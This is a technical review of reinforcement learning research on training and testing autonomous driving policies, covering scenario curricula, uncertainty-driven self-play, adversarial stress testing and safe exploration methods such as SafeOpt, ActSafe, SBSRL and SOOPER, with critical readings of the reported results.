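The study measured collision and off-road rates separately, and both fell close to zero on the test scenarios. The results were less favourable in a comparison with human driving, one version of which had the trained policy drive one vehicle while the others followed their recorded paths. The off-road score, where 1 means a perfect match with human driving, was 0.80 for random selection and between 0.42 and 0.65 for the curricula. The recorded drivers almost never left the road, so the lower scores suggest that agents trained with a curriculum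 left it more often than those trained with random selection. The version of learnability that counts unsafe arrivals as successes had the lowest score.

Learnability also tended to favour scenarios with few vehicles as training went on. CL4AD calculates p as the share of vehicles that reach their goals. One failure among two vehicles gives a learnability of 0.25, but one among twenty gives only 0.0475, so a lone failure in heavy traffic gets low priority. Keeping too few scenarios also slowed safety gains. When CL4AD kept only the 100 highest-ranked scenarios out of 1,000, collision and off-road rates stayed higher early in training, because many of the remaining safety failures were in the scenarios it had dropped.

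### Comparing uncertainty with the other scores

Neither driving study tested epistemic uncertainty as a score, so they do not show whether it would choose better scenarios than regret or learnability.

In the most direct comparison, Alverio and colleagues tested two scores for choosing which stored transitions a maze agent should replay. Ranking transitions by temporal-difference error brought no significant benefit, while ranking them by epistemic uncertainty sped up learning, especially in longer mazes. The Atari results in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* also favor ranking by uncertainty. Both studies concern which stored transitions an agent learns from, not which situations it enters.

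Zhang and colleagues found that choosing goals by ensemble disagreement worked better on most tasks than favouring goals where the agent's performance was changing quickly. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, it also beat a method that generates goals of intermediate difficulty. They did not test regret. RARE's advantage over Go-Explore, which favours rarely visited states much as a novelty score would, suggests that regret may work better than novelty, but the two methods differ in too many other respects to isolate the effect of regret.

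*TRACED* (2025) notes that earlier work on choosing levels tried the entropy of the policy's action probabilities as well as temporal-difference error. This entropy measures epistemic uncertainty poorly, so even a fair comparison with it would show little about whether epistemic uncertainty is useful for choosing levels. A direct test would keep CL4AD's simulator and sampling rule, add ensemble disagreement as an eighth score, and measure collisions over full-length drives.

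## Using other agents to create situations a policy is unsure of

A curriculum picks from situations that the simulator already contains, but other simulated drivers that learn to cut in or block a lane can create situations that nobody recorded or designed. Most researchers have rewarded these drivers for causing failures, usually collisions. A study from October 2026 instead rewards them for making other drivers uncertain. It tests an idea that Hoel and colleagues had proposed but not tried, that an agent's uncertainty should guide its training.

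### Rewarding cars for raising their neighbours' uncertainty

In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg use self-play, in which one neural network drives all 32 cars in a traffic scene and learns from all of them. Every car earns the ordinary driving reward. In each episode, a random half are probing cars, which also earn a bonus for raising the epistemic uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours. The rest are neutral cars, which don't get this bonus, and all cars are neutral in testing.

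The uncertainty estimate comes from Monte Carlo dropout with five passes through the network. It is the standard deviation of the five value estimates plus the mutual information between the five sets of action probabilities. If the value estimates for a car's situation are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, their standard deviation is 0.17. With a mutual information of 0.10, the car's uncertainty is 0.27.

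The bonus at each step is the average change in the neighbours' uncertainty U since the previous step:

bonus = (1/3) Σ [U_j(t) − U_j(t−1)]

If the three neighbours' uncertainties go from 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.35, 0.30 and 0.46, the probing car earns the average increase, 0.07. A bonus for the level of uncertainty would reward a probing car for staying beside cars that were already uncertain. If three neighbours stayed at 0.9 for fifty steps, the car would earn 45 points, while a bonus for the change would earn it nothing after the initial rise. With a bonus for the change, repeatedly raising and lowering the same neighbours' uncertainty also earns nothing overall, because the rises and falls cancel out (ignoring the discount).

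However, a probing car earns the bonus whether or not it caused the change. It can follow another car into a difficult junction, collect the bonus as that car's uncertainty rises, and drive away before the uncertainty falls. Marvi and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of bonus, so the case for rewarding the change is supported only by argument.

Training took 1.5 billion steps, or about nine hours on one graphics card. The bonus was zero for the first 750 million steps so that the cars could learn to drive before they learned to probe. It then rose to full strength over the next 250 million steps and stayed there.

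One network drives both kinds of car, so it receives a number indicating the car's role, which is 0 for neutral cars and between 0 and 0.5 for probing cars. This number rescales and shifts the network's internal features. An additional training loss penalises the network if the role cannot be recovered from those features, which discourages it from ignoring the number.

### Higher scores and more collisions

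Marvi and colleagues compared their method with standard self-play, using four training runs of each. The score is the share of cars that reach their goal without a collision. The main test used 10,000 new scenes from Waymo's data, with the network driving every car. They also tested the network on two other datasets, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, without further training. In those tests, the network drove one car while the others followed their recorded paths without reacting, which increased collisions for every method.

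| Test | Measure | Standard self-play | With probing cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Score | 99.29% | 99.41% |
| | Collisions | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| | Off-road events | 0.87% | 1.13% |
| nuPlan | Score | 97.97% | 99.12% |
| | Collisions | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| | Off-road events | 1.36% | 1.15% |
| Argoverse 2 | Score | 78.03% | 82.39% |
| | Collisions | 9.66% | 9.84% |
| | Off-road events | 30.07% | 26.67% |

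On the Waymo scenes, the evidence that the method increased collisions is at least as strong as the evidence that it raised the score. The paper describes the higher score as statistically significant (p < 0.05), but a standard two-sided test on the published averages and spreads gives p-values of about 0.08 for the score, 0.04 for collisions and 0.03 for off-road events.

Marvi and colleagues prefer the score because a car can avoid collisions by driving too timidly to reach its goal. They attribute the extra collisions to failed attempts rather than reckless driving, since the share of cars that collided and still reached their goal fell from 0.33% to 0.29%, but collisions during failed attempts still count. Timidity also explains little of the 0.33-percentage-point difference in collisions, because standard self-play left only slightly more cars unfinished than the new method did (0.24%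 compared with 0.20%).

The collision rate must also include events that the score excludes. With probing cars in training, 99.72% of cars reached their goal. Even if every other car collided, and we add the 0.29% that collided but still arrived, the collision rate would be only 0.57%, not 2.25%. Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide*, which covers the simulator used in the study, describes a default mode in which the score excludes events after a car first reaches its goal. But this mode also removes the other cars at that point, so it could explain extra off-road events more easily than extra collisions. The study does not state which mode it used.

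*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses a stricter score, which requires a car to avoid collisions and stay on the road for the whole episode. On Waymo, standard self-play would score at most 98.08% by that standard and self-play with probing cars at most 97.75%, so the ranking might reverse.

The nuPlan result is the best evidence for the method, because the score improved by more than the variation between runs and no other measure got worse. Most of the gain came from cars reaching their goals more often. Collisions fell by only 0.08 percentage points. The gain on Argoverse 2 was larger but less certain, because the standard method's scores varied by almost three points between runs. The off-road figures on Argoverse 2 are also inflated for every method, because the researchers had to approximate the road edges, which led to some legal turns being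 counted as leaving the road.

Marvi and colleagues attribute the better transfer to a wider range of learned behaviour. They projected the network's memory states onto three dimensions and divided the space into 8,000 cells. Cars trained with probing visited 35.7% of the cells, compared with 19.3% for standard self-play. This fits their explanation but does not show that the wider range caused the better transfer.

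### What the gain depends on

The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time and measured the score on the Waymo scenes.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 99.29% |
| Dropout, no probing cars | 98.50% |
| Full method | 99.41% |
| No role signal | 99.18% |
| No warm-up | 98.84% |
| Bonus from 1 neighbour | 98.97% |
| Bonus from 5 neighbours | 99.22% |
| Bonus from 10 neighbours | 98.99% |
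| 75% probing cars | 99.04% |
| 25% probing cars | 99.40% |

Dropout alone lowered the score by 0.79 points, so the probing cars had to make up that loss before they could raise the score overall. An uncertainty estimate that did not disturb the driving network might allow a larger gain. Removing the roles erased the gain, which suggests that cars benefit from meeting probing drivers but not from having to behave like them.

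Most of the altered versions scored below standard self-play, so the small gain on Waymo depends on the right settings. The researchers compared the settings on the same 10,000 scenes they used for the main result, which may have made that result look better than it would on new scenes. They did not use nuPlan or Argoverse 2 in these comparisons, so the results on those datasets are more convincing.

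Making the traffic more varied did not help by itself. Marvi and colleagues gave cars five distinguishable driving styles, different amounts of randomness, or different reward weights, and all three versions scored below standard self-play on every dataset. The version with different reward weights, modelled on a system called Gigaflow, did worst, with 94.70% on Waymo. This is weak evidence about Gigaflow itself. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that Gigaflow drove more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents. None of the three versions rewarded cars for exposing another driver's weaknesses, so these results don't show whether uncertainty is a better target than collisions.

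### Uncertainty and the failure rate

The case for probing depends on uncertainty being high where the policy drives badly. Marvi and colleagues tested this by sorting about 113,000 car episodes from the Waymo test into ten equal groups by uncertainty. The share that ended in a collision, an off-road event or an unreached goal rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain. Across all episodes, the separate rates for these three failures add up to about 3.6%, so the overall failure rate was at most that. The most uncertain tenth therefore contained at least two-fifths of all the failures, and a developer could find these with much less searching.

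They also used 1,000 training scenes to fit a curve that converts uncertainty into a probability of failure. On the test scenes, the predicted and observed failure rates differed by 1.4 percentage points on average (an expected calibration error of 0.014). This is weaker evidence than the sorted groups, because giving every car the overall failure rate would also produce a small calibration error without helping to find the dangerous episodes.

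### Searching for failures directly

A developer can also search for failures without measuring uncertainty. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail, and applies it to a prototype system that prevents aircraft collisions. The searching agent controls the system's surroundings, such as other aircraft, pedestrians or sensor noise. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the agent needs only the likelihood of each disturbance and whether a failure occurred.

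Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give a version of the reward for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each step, the searching agent loses more points if the pedestrian's movement or the sensor noise is unusual. If the run ends without a collision, it loses another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. If one collision requires ten steps that lose 2 points each, and another requires ten steps that lose 5 each, their totals are −20 and −50, so the likelier collision earns a higher reward. A run that ends with the pedestrian three metres away scores below −13,000.

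*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more likely failures than a tree search did, and with less computation. But the distance term guides the search, and other tasks may not have similar guidance. Koren and Kochenderfer point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) that without such guidance, a searching agent may learn to take only likely actions and never find a failure. Using Go-Explore's restarts, they found failures without the distance term in crossing scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods had found none.

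Another way to find rare failures is to learn from an agent's earlier mistakes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that, after 300,000 episodes of training, fell only once in about 110,000 episodes. They used records from earlier in training, when it fell much more often, to train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the agent's stage of training. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions from the usual distribution and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability.

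This search found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, it found a collision after 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The same predictions can help estimate how often the agent fails. If the search tries one kind of start ten times as often as it normally occurs, each failure from that start counts as a tenth of a failure. In the driving task, 750 test runs were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000.

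The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. If training introduces a new kind of mistake, the predictor may assign it a low probability. The humanoid predictor partly addresses this by giving higher probabilities to starting positions unlike those in its data, which adds a form of epistemic uncertainty to the search. Uesato and colleagues suggested training the agent on the failures they found, but used them only for testing.

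### Impossible scenes

Critics argue that failure-seeking opponents produce collisions no driver could avoid. If every action ends in a crash and the same penalty, the agent can't learn which action is better. It may also learn to stay still. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes how agents can stop heading for their goals when penalties are much more common than rewards.

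Corso and colleagues found this problem in stress testing. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the basic method returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian approached a car that had already stopped. When the researchers rewarded the search for finding failures that differed from earlier ones, pedestrians still caused 15, but in four others the car drove too close to a pedestrian, and in six the rear car followed the front one too closely.

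In a separate experiment, the researchers counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken rules about safe distances and proper braking. The car was then partly at fault in every failure the search found, so changing the definition of failure removed much of the problem without measuring uncertainty.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a generator of dangerous traffic produces unsolvable scenes. A scene counted as solvable if an expert driving program that knows where every other vehicle will go avoided a collision and completed at least 85% of the route. Of about 15,000 candidate scenes, 606 (4%) were unsolvable. Training the generator to prefer solvable scenes reduced that number to 20. The scenes remained about as dangerous as before, with vehicles coming within 0.58 seconds of a collision on average.

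The 4% figure may understate the problem because it covers all 32 candidates for each original scene. On average, more than one candidate per scene was unsolvable, and a collision-seeking method picks the candidate most likely to cause a crash. The expert program is also an imperfect test of whether a scene can be solved. A better driver might solve some scenes that the program can't, and because the program knows the future, it might solve some that are impossible for a driver who doesn't.

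Mei and colleagues then trained driving agents on different scenes and measured how often they crashed.

| Training scenes | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes in adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| With collision-seeking opponents | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| With opponents trained to leave a way out | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| As above, favouring predicted failures | 11.8% | 31.4% |

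Training against ordinary collision-seeking opponents still made the agent safer than training on recorded traffic alone, even though these opponents created unsolvable scenes. Removing most of the unsolvable scenes reduced crashes in recorded traffic by another 1.2 points, a difference within the variation between runs.

Choosing scenes by their predicted probability of failure brought a larger improvement, 3.0 points. A network predicts this probability from the policy's current actions and Q-values in states from its last attempt at each scene. Mei and colleagues had already removed most of the impossible situations, on which a curriculum based on failure would normally waste practice. The full method also reached a crash rate below 16% in recorded traffic with 40.6% fewer training steps than the collision-seeking method.

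### Unrealistic behaviour

A solvable scene can still be unrealistic, for example if the other driver swerves in a way that no person would. *CurricuVLM* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by choosing opponents' movements from the predictions of a model trained on real traffic. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe each dangerous incident from images. After a batch of incidents, GPT-4o looks for a pattern and names the side where the agent is weak, such as the left or the front. The system then favours predicted paths that are likely in real traffic and would hit the agent on that side.

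In dangerous test scenes, CurricuVLM's agent crashed 25.1% of the time, compared with 39.7% for an agent trained only on recorded traffic. The crash rate was 32.1% for an agent trained against ordinary collision-seeking opponents and 26.2% for one trained on scenes chosen by predicted collision probability. The dangerous scenes came from CurricuVLM's own generator, which probably favoured its agent. In recorded traffic, CurricuVLM's agent crashed 16.0% of the time, slightly more often than the agents trained against collision-seeking opponents (15.5%) and on scenes chosen by predicted collision probability (15.1%).

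Sheng and colleagues also replaced the realistic paths with simple curves aimed at the agent. In the dangerous scenes, the agent trained this way crashed 29.4% of the time and completed 60.8% of its route on average. The agent trained only on recorded traffic crashed more often but completed 65.2%, and the one trained with realistic paths completed 73.4%. This is some evidence that unrealistic opponents make an agent safer but less able to complete its route. But they trained each version only three times, and route completion with the simple curves varied by about five points between runs.

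*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) also aims for opponents that are both dangerous and plausible. Mei and colleagues point out that plausibility alone is not enough, because a movement can make sense for the other driver and still leave the agent with no safe response.

### Does aiming at uncertainty avoid these problems?

Rewarding opponents for causing epistemic uncertainty should, in principle, steer them away from scenes where a crash is unavoidable. Once a policy has experienced enough unavoidable crashes of one kind, its value estimates for them should be consistently low. If all five dropout passes give a value of −1, their standard deviation is 0, and a probing car gains little by causing that crash again, whereas a collision-seeking opponent would collect its full reward every time.

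This protection depends on the uncertainty falling with experience, and Osband and colleagues showed that dropout does not guarantee this. New kinds of impossible crash would also earn a bonus until the policy learned to predict them.

Seeking out uncertainty does not similarly protect against unrealistic behaviour and could encourage it. A car reversing around a roundabout may cause more uncertainty than an ordinary lane change because the policy has never seen it. Marvi and colleagues' method discourages such behaviour mainly by keeping the ordinary driving reward for the probing cars, so they lose points if they crash or leave the road. A failure-seeking opponent could have similar restraints, such as a penalty for leaving the road or for moving unlike a human driver.

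Marvi and colleagues argue that separately trained adversaries tend to behave unrealistically, but they did not include a failure-seeking opponent in their experiments or measure how realistic or solvable their scenes were. In their example scenes, switching a trained car from neutral to probing led to collisions. They describe these collisions as a by-product of the car's search for uncertain situations.

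We can't tell from the separate studies which target is better, because Mei and colleagues trained their agents for one million steps on 382 scenes, while Marvi and colleagues trained theirs for 1.5 billion steps in a different simulator. A fair comparison would need both kinds of opponent in the same simulator, with the same driving reward and amount of training. Replacing a neutral car with Mei and colleagues' expert program could then show how many of the crashes were unavoidable.

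## Exploring uncertain states inside a set of safe policies

Unlike the simulated cars in these driving studies, a robot learning in the real world has to collect data about uncertain situations without causing an accident. Safe exploration means gathering new experience while staying within safety limits both during and after training.

A single estimate of epistemic uncertainty can both drive and limit this exploration. The agent looks for policies that lead into uncertain states, but considers only policies that would stay within a safety limit even if its most pessimistic plausible predictions were true. As it collects data, its predictions become more precise, more policies pass the safety test, and it can explore further.

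### Enlarging a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an early method of this kind for tuning problems in which every trial has to be acceptable. One of the paper's applications was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could cause pain.

SafeOpt starts with at least one safe setting and a threshold h that every trial's score has to reach. It also needs a number L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance between settings. A Gaussian process gives each setting x a range of plausible scores, from a lower bound l(x) to an upper bound u(x). A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

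l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose an engineer can set a robot's controller to 2, 4 or 6, and a score below 0 means damage. The score changes by at most 2 points for each unit change in the setting, and trials at 2 have shown a score of almost exactly 6. The score at 4 must be at least 6 − 2 × 2 = 2, so 4 is safe to try. The score at 6 could be as low as 6 − 2 × 4 = −2, which would mean damage, so 6 is not safe to try.

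The Gaussian process puts the score at setting 4 between 3 and 5. If it is 3, the score at setting 6 could be as low as 3 − 4 = −1. But if it is near 5, setting 6 is safe. Sui and colleagues call a setting like 4 an expander, because trying it might enlarge the safe set. If a few trials at setting 4 narrow its range to between 4.2 and 4.8, the score at setting 6 must be at least 4.2 − 4 = 0.2, and the engineer can try it. Suppose it scores 8, which makes it the best of the three.

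SafeOpt also keeps track of the safe settings that might have the highest score. At each step, it tries the setting with the widest range of plausible scores among these and the expanders.

### Why optimism can get stuck

Without a safety rule, an optimistic agent, which chooses settings by their upper bounds, may try setting 6 before anyone knows whether it is safe. Sui and colleagues report that GP-UCB, a standard optimistic algorithm, made unsafe choices in their experiments.

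Restricting the optimistic agent to the safe set creates a different problem. Because the agent seeks only reward, it won't try a safe setting that cannot score higher than its current one, even if doing so would show that a better setting is safe. In the example, the score at 2 is 6 and the score at 4 is at most 5, so the agent stays at 2 and never finds out that 6 is safe and scores 8.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the same effect in a method that seeks information about the best setting. The method expands the safe set only while the best setting might lie near the set's boundary. After that, it can spend many trials inside the set while a better safe setting remains outside. A method that only explores does the opposite, testing the boundary in ever finer detail before it looks inside. The paper's algorithm therefore combines the two methods.

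SafeOpt cannot reach every safe setting. If setting 6 would damage the robot and an excellent setting lies at 8, the trials at 2 and 4 can never show that 8 is safe. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting it could reach through a chain of safe trials. They prove that, with high probability, every trial is safe and SafeOpt comes within a chosen margin of that setting after a finite number of trials. The proof requires a correct value of L and a limit on how complicated the unknown function can be.

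Later versions applied the idea to robots. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses the Gaussian process's lower bounds instead of requiring L to be specified. It notes that the most uncertain safe settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe set, so trying them also tends to enlarge the set. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that the safe set must grow within a finite number of trials unless no further growth is possible.

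An agent has to travel to a state and get out again, whereas an engineer can enter a controller setting directly. The floor of a crater may be safe for a rover even though the crater's walls are too steep to climb. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore counts a state as safe only if the agent can also reach it and return safely. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends these conditions to environments where the same action can have different results.

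### ActSafe

SafeOpt and its successors keep an explicit set of safe options, which is practical for a controller with a few parameters but not for a neural network. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works with policies of 750,000 parameters. At each step, the agent receives a reward and a cost, such as a cost of 1 for hitting an obstacle. The expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a limit d.

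The agent learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and estimates the epistemic uncertainty σ of each prediction. A model is plausible if its predictions stay within β × σ of the average prediction, where β sets how cautious the agent is. If the average prediction is that a car will slide 0.5 metres in a bend, σ is 0.1 and β is 2, then a plausible model predicts a slide between 0.3 and 0.7 metres.

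The agent checks a policy by calculating the policy's expected cost under the plausible model that makes it highest. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 10, and the agent has three plausible models and is choosing between three ways of driving around a track.

| Policy | Expected cost in each model | Average cost | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2, 2, 3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Medium | 6, 7, 9 | 7.3 | 4 |
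| Fast | 6, 7, 12 | 8.3 | 9 |

All three policies have an average cost below 10, but the fast one fails the test because its cost could be 12. The agent picks the medium policy, which has the higher uncertainty of the two that pass. OPAX, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, explores without a safety limit and would pick the fast policy.

In symbols, ActSafe chooses the policy π that maximises

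E[Σ ‖σ(s,a)‖], subject to J(π, f) ≤ d for every plausible model f

The sum is the model's total uncertainty over the states and actions of an episode, and J(π, f) is the expected total cost of policy π if model f is correct. To calculate the expected uncertainty, the agent uses the plausible model that makes it largest. The agent therefore searches the same set of models for both the most informative and the most harmful outcomes.

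The agent then drives one episode with the chosen policy, adds the data to its model and repeats. If the medium policy's episode shows that the tyres grip better than the most pessimistic model predicted, the costs for the fast policy might narrow to 6, 7 and 8, and the agent could then try it. The agent ignores the reward for a fixed number of these exploratory episodes, then maximises it under the same cost limit.

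### The guarantee and its assumptions

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, where the developer chooses δ. After enough exploring episodes, the agent also finds a policy whose reward is within ε of the reward of the best policy it can reach by enlarging the safe set. SafeOpt uses the same kind of reachable optimum.

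The proof assumes the agent starts with at least one safe policy. It also assumes the environment is smooth, meaning a small change in the state or action has a limited effect on the next state and the cost. Collisions fit this assumption poorly, because a few centimetres can separate a clean pass from an impact.

The model must also be calibrated, meaning here that the true environment is always one of the plausible models, except with probability δ. A Gaussian process meets this condition if the developer chooses a suitable kernel and knows a limit on how complicated the environment is. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and they are most likely to fail to meet the condition in rare states. If all the models share a mistake, such as predicting a low cost for driving into a closed lane, a dangerous policy would pass the test.

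The limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy can meet it and still have some episodes that end very badly. A policy with a cost of zero in 19 episodes out of 20 and 200 in the other has an expected cost of 10, so it would pass in the example above. A limit of zero avoids this problem because costs cannot be negative, so the average is zero only if every episode has a cost of zero. But it may leave the agent with no policy that it can show to be safe.

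The number of exploring episodes the theorem requires is also too large to be a practical guide. It grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by 64 or more.

### How well ActSafe works

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum without letting it turn too fast, and swinging up a pole on a cart without letting the cart move too far from the centre. ActSafe never broke either limit during its ten episodes of exploration. OPAX and a version of ActSafe that used only the model's average prediction both did. This is good evidence that the safety came from pessimism about the model's uncertainty, at least in tasks this small. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the other two.

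In the pendulum task, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the range of states well, but ActSafe stayed inside the safety boundary. An agent that never crosses this boundary can learn where it lies, but collects no data from beyond it. A developer who wants examples of accidents or of recovering from a skid still needs a simulator.

For larger tasks, the researchers used an ensemble of neural networks that learn from camera images. Finding the worst plausible model is too difficult there, so the agent adds a penalty of λ times the uncertainty to the predicted cost. If a policy has a predicted cost of 7 and an uncertainty of 2, its penalized cost is 9 when λ is 1 and 11 when λ is 2, so it meets a limit of 10 only with the smaller λ. Earlier work showed that a suitable λ ensures that the estimate is pessimistic, but As and colleagues treated λ as a setting to tune.

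They tested this version on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching hazards. Each training run began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps, in which breaking the safety limit carried no penalty. The warm-up replaces the safe starting policy in the theorem, because a network with random weights cannot be used to show that any policy is safe. It was only 4% of the five million training steps, but a real robot would need a supervised place to do it.

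The limit on average cost was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. If each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the cost, a robot can touch hazards for 25 steps in every episode and still count as safe. Across ten runs with different random seeds, ActSafe broke this limit much less than the methods it was compared with. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method that had much higher costs.

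ActSafe's low costs depended on its policy optimiser as well as its pessimism. The optimiser adds a steep penalty as the cost approaches the limit. When the researchers replaced it with a more common one, the agent no longer stayed within the limit throughout training, even after the warm-up.

The researchers also made the Safety Gym tasks harder by removing the rewards that guide the robot towards its goal. ActSafe did much better than an agent that sought only the reward, and it broke the limit only once. This result supports the argument that a safe agent needs a reason to explore other than the reward.

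The safety limit can speed up learning. In a version of the pole-and-cart task with few rewards, ActSafe learned enough to perform the task from one million exploration steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million and broke the limit. As and colleagues explain that OPAX took longer to reach the states that brought a reward because it could also explore the forbidden states.

### Checking each sampled model

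ActSafe's guarantee depends on the worst plausible model, but its practical version replaces that model with an adjustable penalty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also avoids searching for the worst model. Its method, SBSRL, draws a fixed number of models at random from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to stay within the limit in every one.

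A random sample will probably not include the worst plausible model, but if it is large enough, at least one of its models is very likely to be close to the true environment. The agent does not need to know which one, because the policy has to meet the cost limit in all of them. The method also lowers the limit slightly to allow for the remaining difference between that model and the true environment. If the limit is 10 and the allowance is 1, every sampled model has to predict a cost of at most 9. A policy with predicted costs of 6, 7 and 8.8 passes, and its true expected cost is at most 9.8, whichever of the three models is close to the truth.

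The number of samples this requires can be very large. If a randomly sampled model has probability p of being close enough to the truth, the method needs log δ / log(1 − p) samples to have probability 1 − δ that at least one is close. This p shrinks as the state takes more numbers to describe. If the chance of being close is one in ten for each number, a state with two numbers needs about 300 samples for 95% confidence, and a state with seven needs about 30 million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be large but report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. They used 30 with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks.

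As the agent collects data, SBSRL corrects any sampled prediction that falls outside the range still consistent with the data. This makes the sampled models more alike, so policies that once failed the safety check in one of them can pass.

### Exploration as a requirement

SBSRL also changes how the agent explores, by maximising the reward only among policies whose total uncertainty reaches a set minimum. Suppose the agent can choose between three safe policies.

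| Safe policy | Predicted reward | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 10 | 1 |
| New route | 8 | 4 |
| Long detour | 3 | 9 |

ActSafe would take the long detour while exploring, because it ignores the reward. With a minimum uncertainty of 3, SBSRL takes the new route, which has the highest reward among the policies that qualify. An agent with an uncertainty bonus would take the new route only if the bonus's weight was between about 0.67 and 1. It would stay on the familiar route with a smaller weight and take the detour with a larger one.

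If the familiar route already had an uncertainty of 4, SBSRL would take it, and the minimum would make no difference. Once no safe policy reaches the minimum uncertainty, the agent stops exploring and maximises the reward alone. Its predictions for all the safe policies are then fairly precise, and Vignola and colleagues use this to prove that the final policy is close to the best one the agent could reach.

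The minimum needs tuning. If it is too high, no safe policy can meet it and exploration stops almost at once, and if it is too low, the agent learns more slowly. In experiments, the researchers found that the choice affected the reward, but they did not find the method especially sensitive to it.

The safety guarantee is similar to ActSafe's. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. For this to hold, the developer has to know how far the initial model can be from the truth, and at least one policy has to be safe, with some margin, in every model within that distance.

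Vignola and colleagues repeated the pendulum and pole-and-cart tasks with five random seeds. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

These results do not test the guarantee directly, because the main experiments used a procedure that the proof does not cover. They drew a new random prediction at every step instead of following each sampled model through a whole episode. In a separate comparison, the procedure from the proof also produced no violations. A variant that drew new models after every episode slightly broke the limit in the pole-and-cart task.

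### Starting from a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that uses a cautious policy, trained beforehand in a simulator or on recorded data, as a backup. A second policy explores for as long as the backup could still finish the episode within the safety limit.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then switching to the backup. Suppose the limit is 10 and the episode has cost 4 so far. If the estimate for the next action is 5, the total is 9 and the agent takes the action. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the backup takes over.

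The exploring policy learns from episodes simulated in the agent's own model. Each episode ends when the backup would take over, and the exploring policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup would have earned from there. If the exploring policy can earn more by staying within the limit, it learns to do so. In two of the simulated tasks, the agent relied on the backup less and less as training went on.

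SOOPER adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward, so it pursues the task while enlarging its safe set. Wendl and colleagues prove that its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as training continues. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy, so its agent could perform very badly while exploring. However, SOOPER needs a complete backup policy that is safe in every model the agent initially considers plausible.

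SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the limit in all five simulated tasks where the environment differed from the one used to train the backup. It also stayed within the limit when the researchers added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, although they had trained the backup without noise.

### Tests on a real car

Both 2026 studies include experiments with a small remote-controlled race car that has to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. The controller acts 60 times a second, and delays in the motors and the motion-tracking cameras make the car hard to predict. The experiments score each collision with a tyre by the car's kinetic energy, so a hard crash counts as worse than a light touch.

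| | SOOPER, simulator start | SOOPER, recorded-data start | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Backup policy trained in a simulator | Backup policy trained on 25,000 real steps | Model trained on 25,000 real steps |
| Random seeds | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Reward | About twice the backup's | Higher than the backup's | Higher than the starting policy's |
| Cost | Within the limit | Within the limit | Within the limit |

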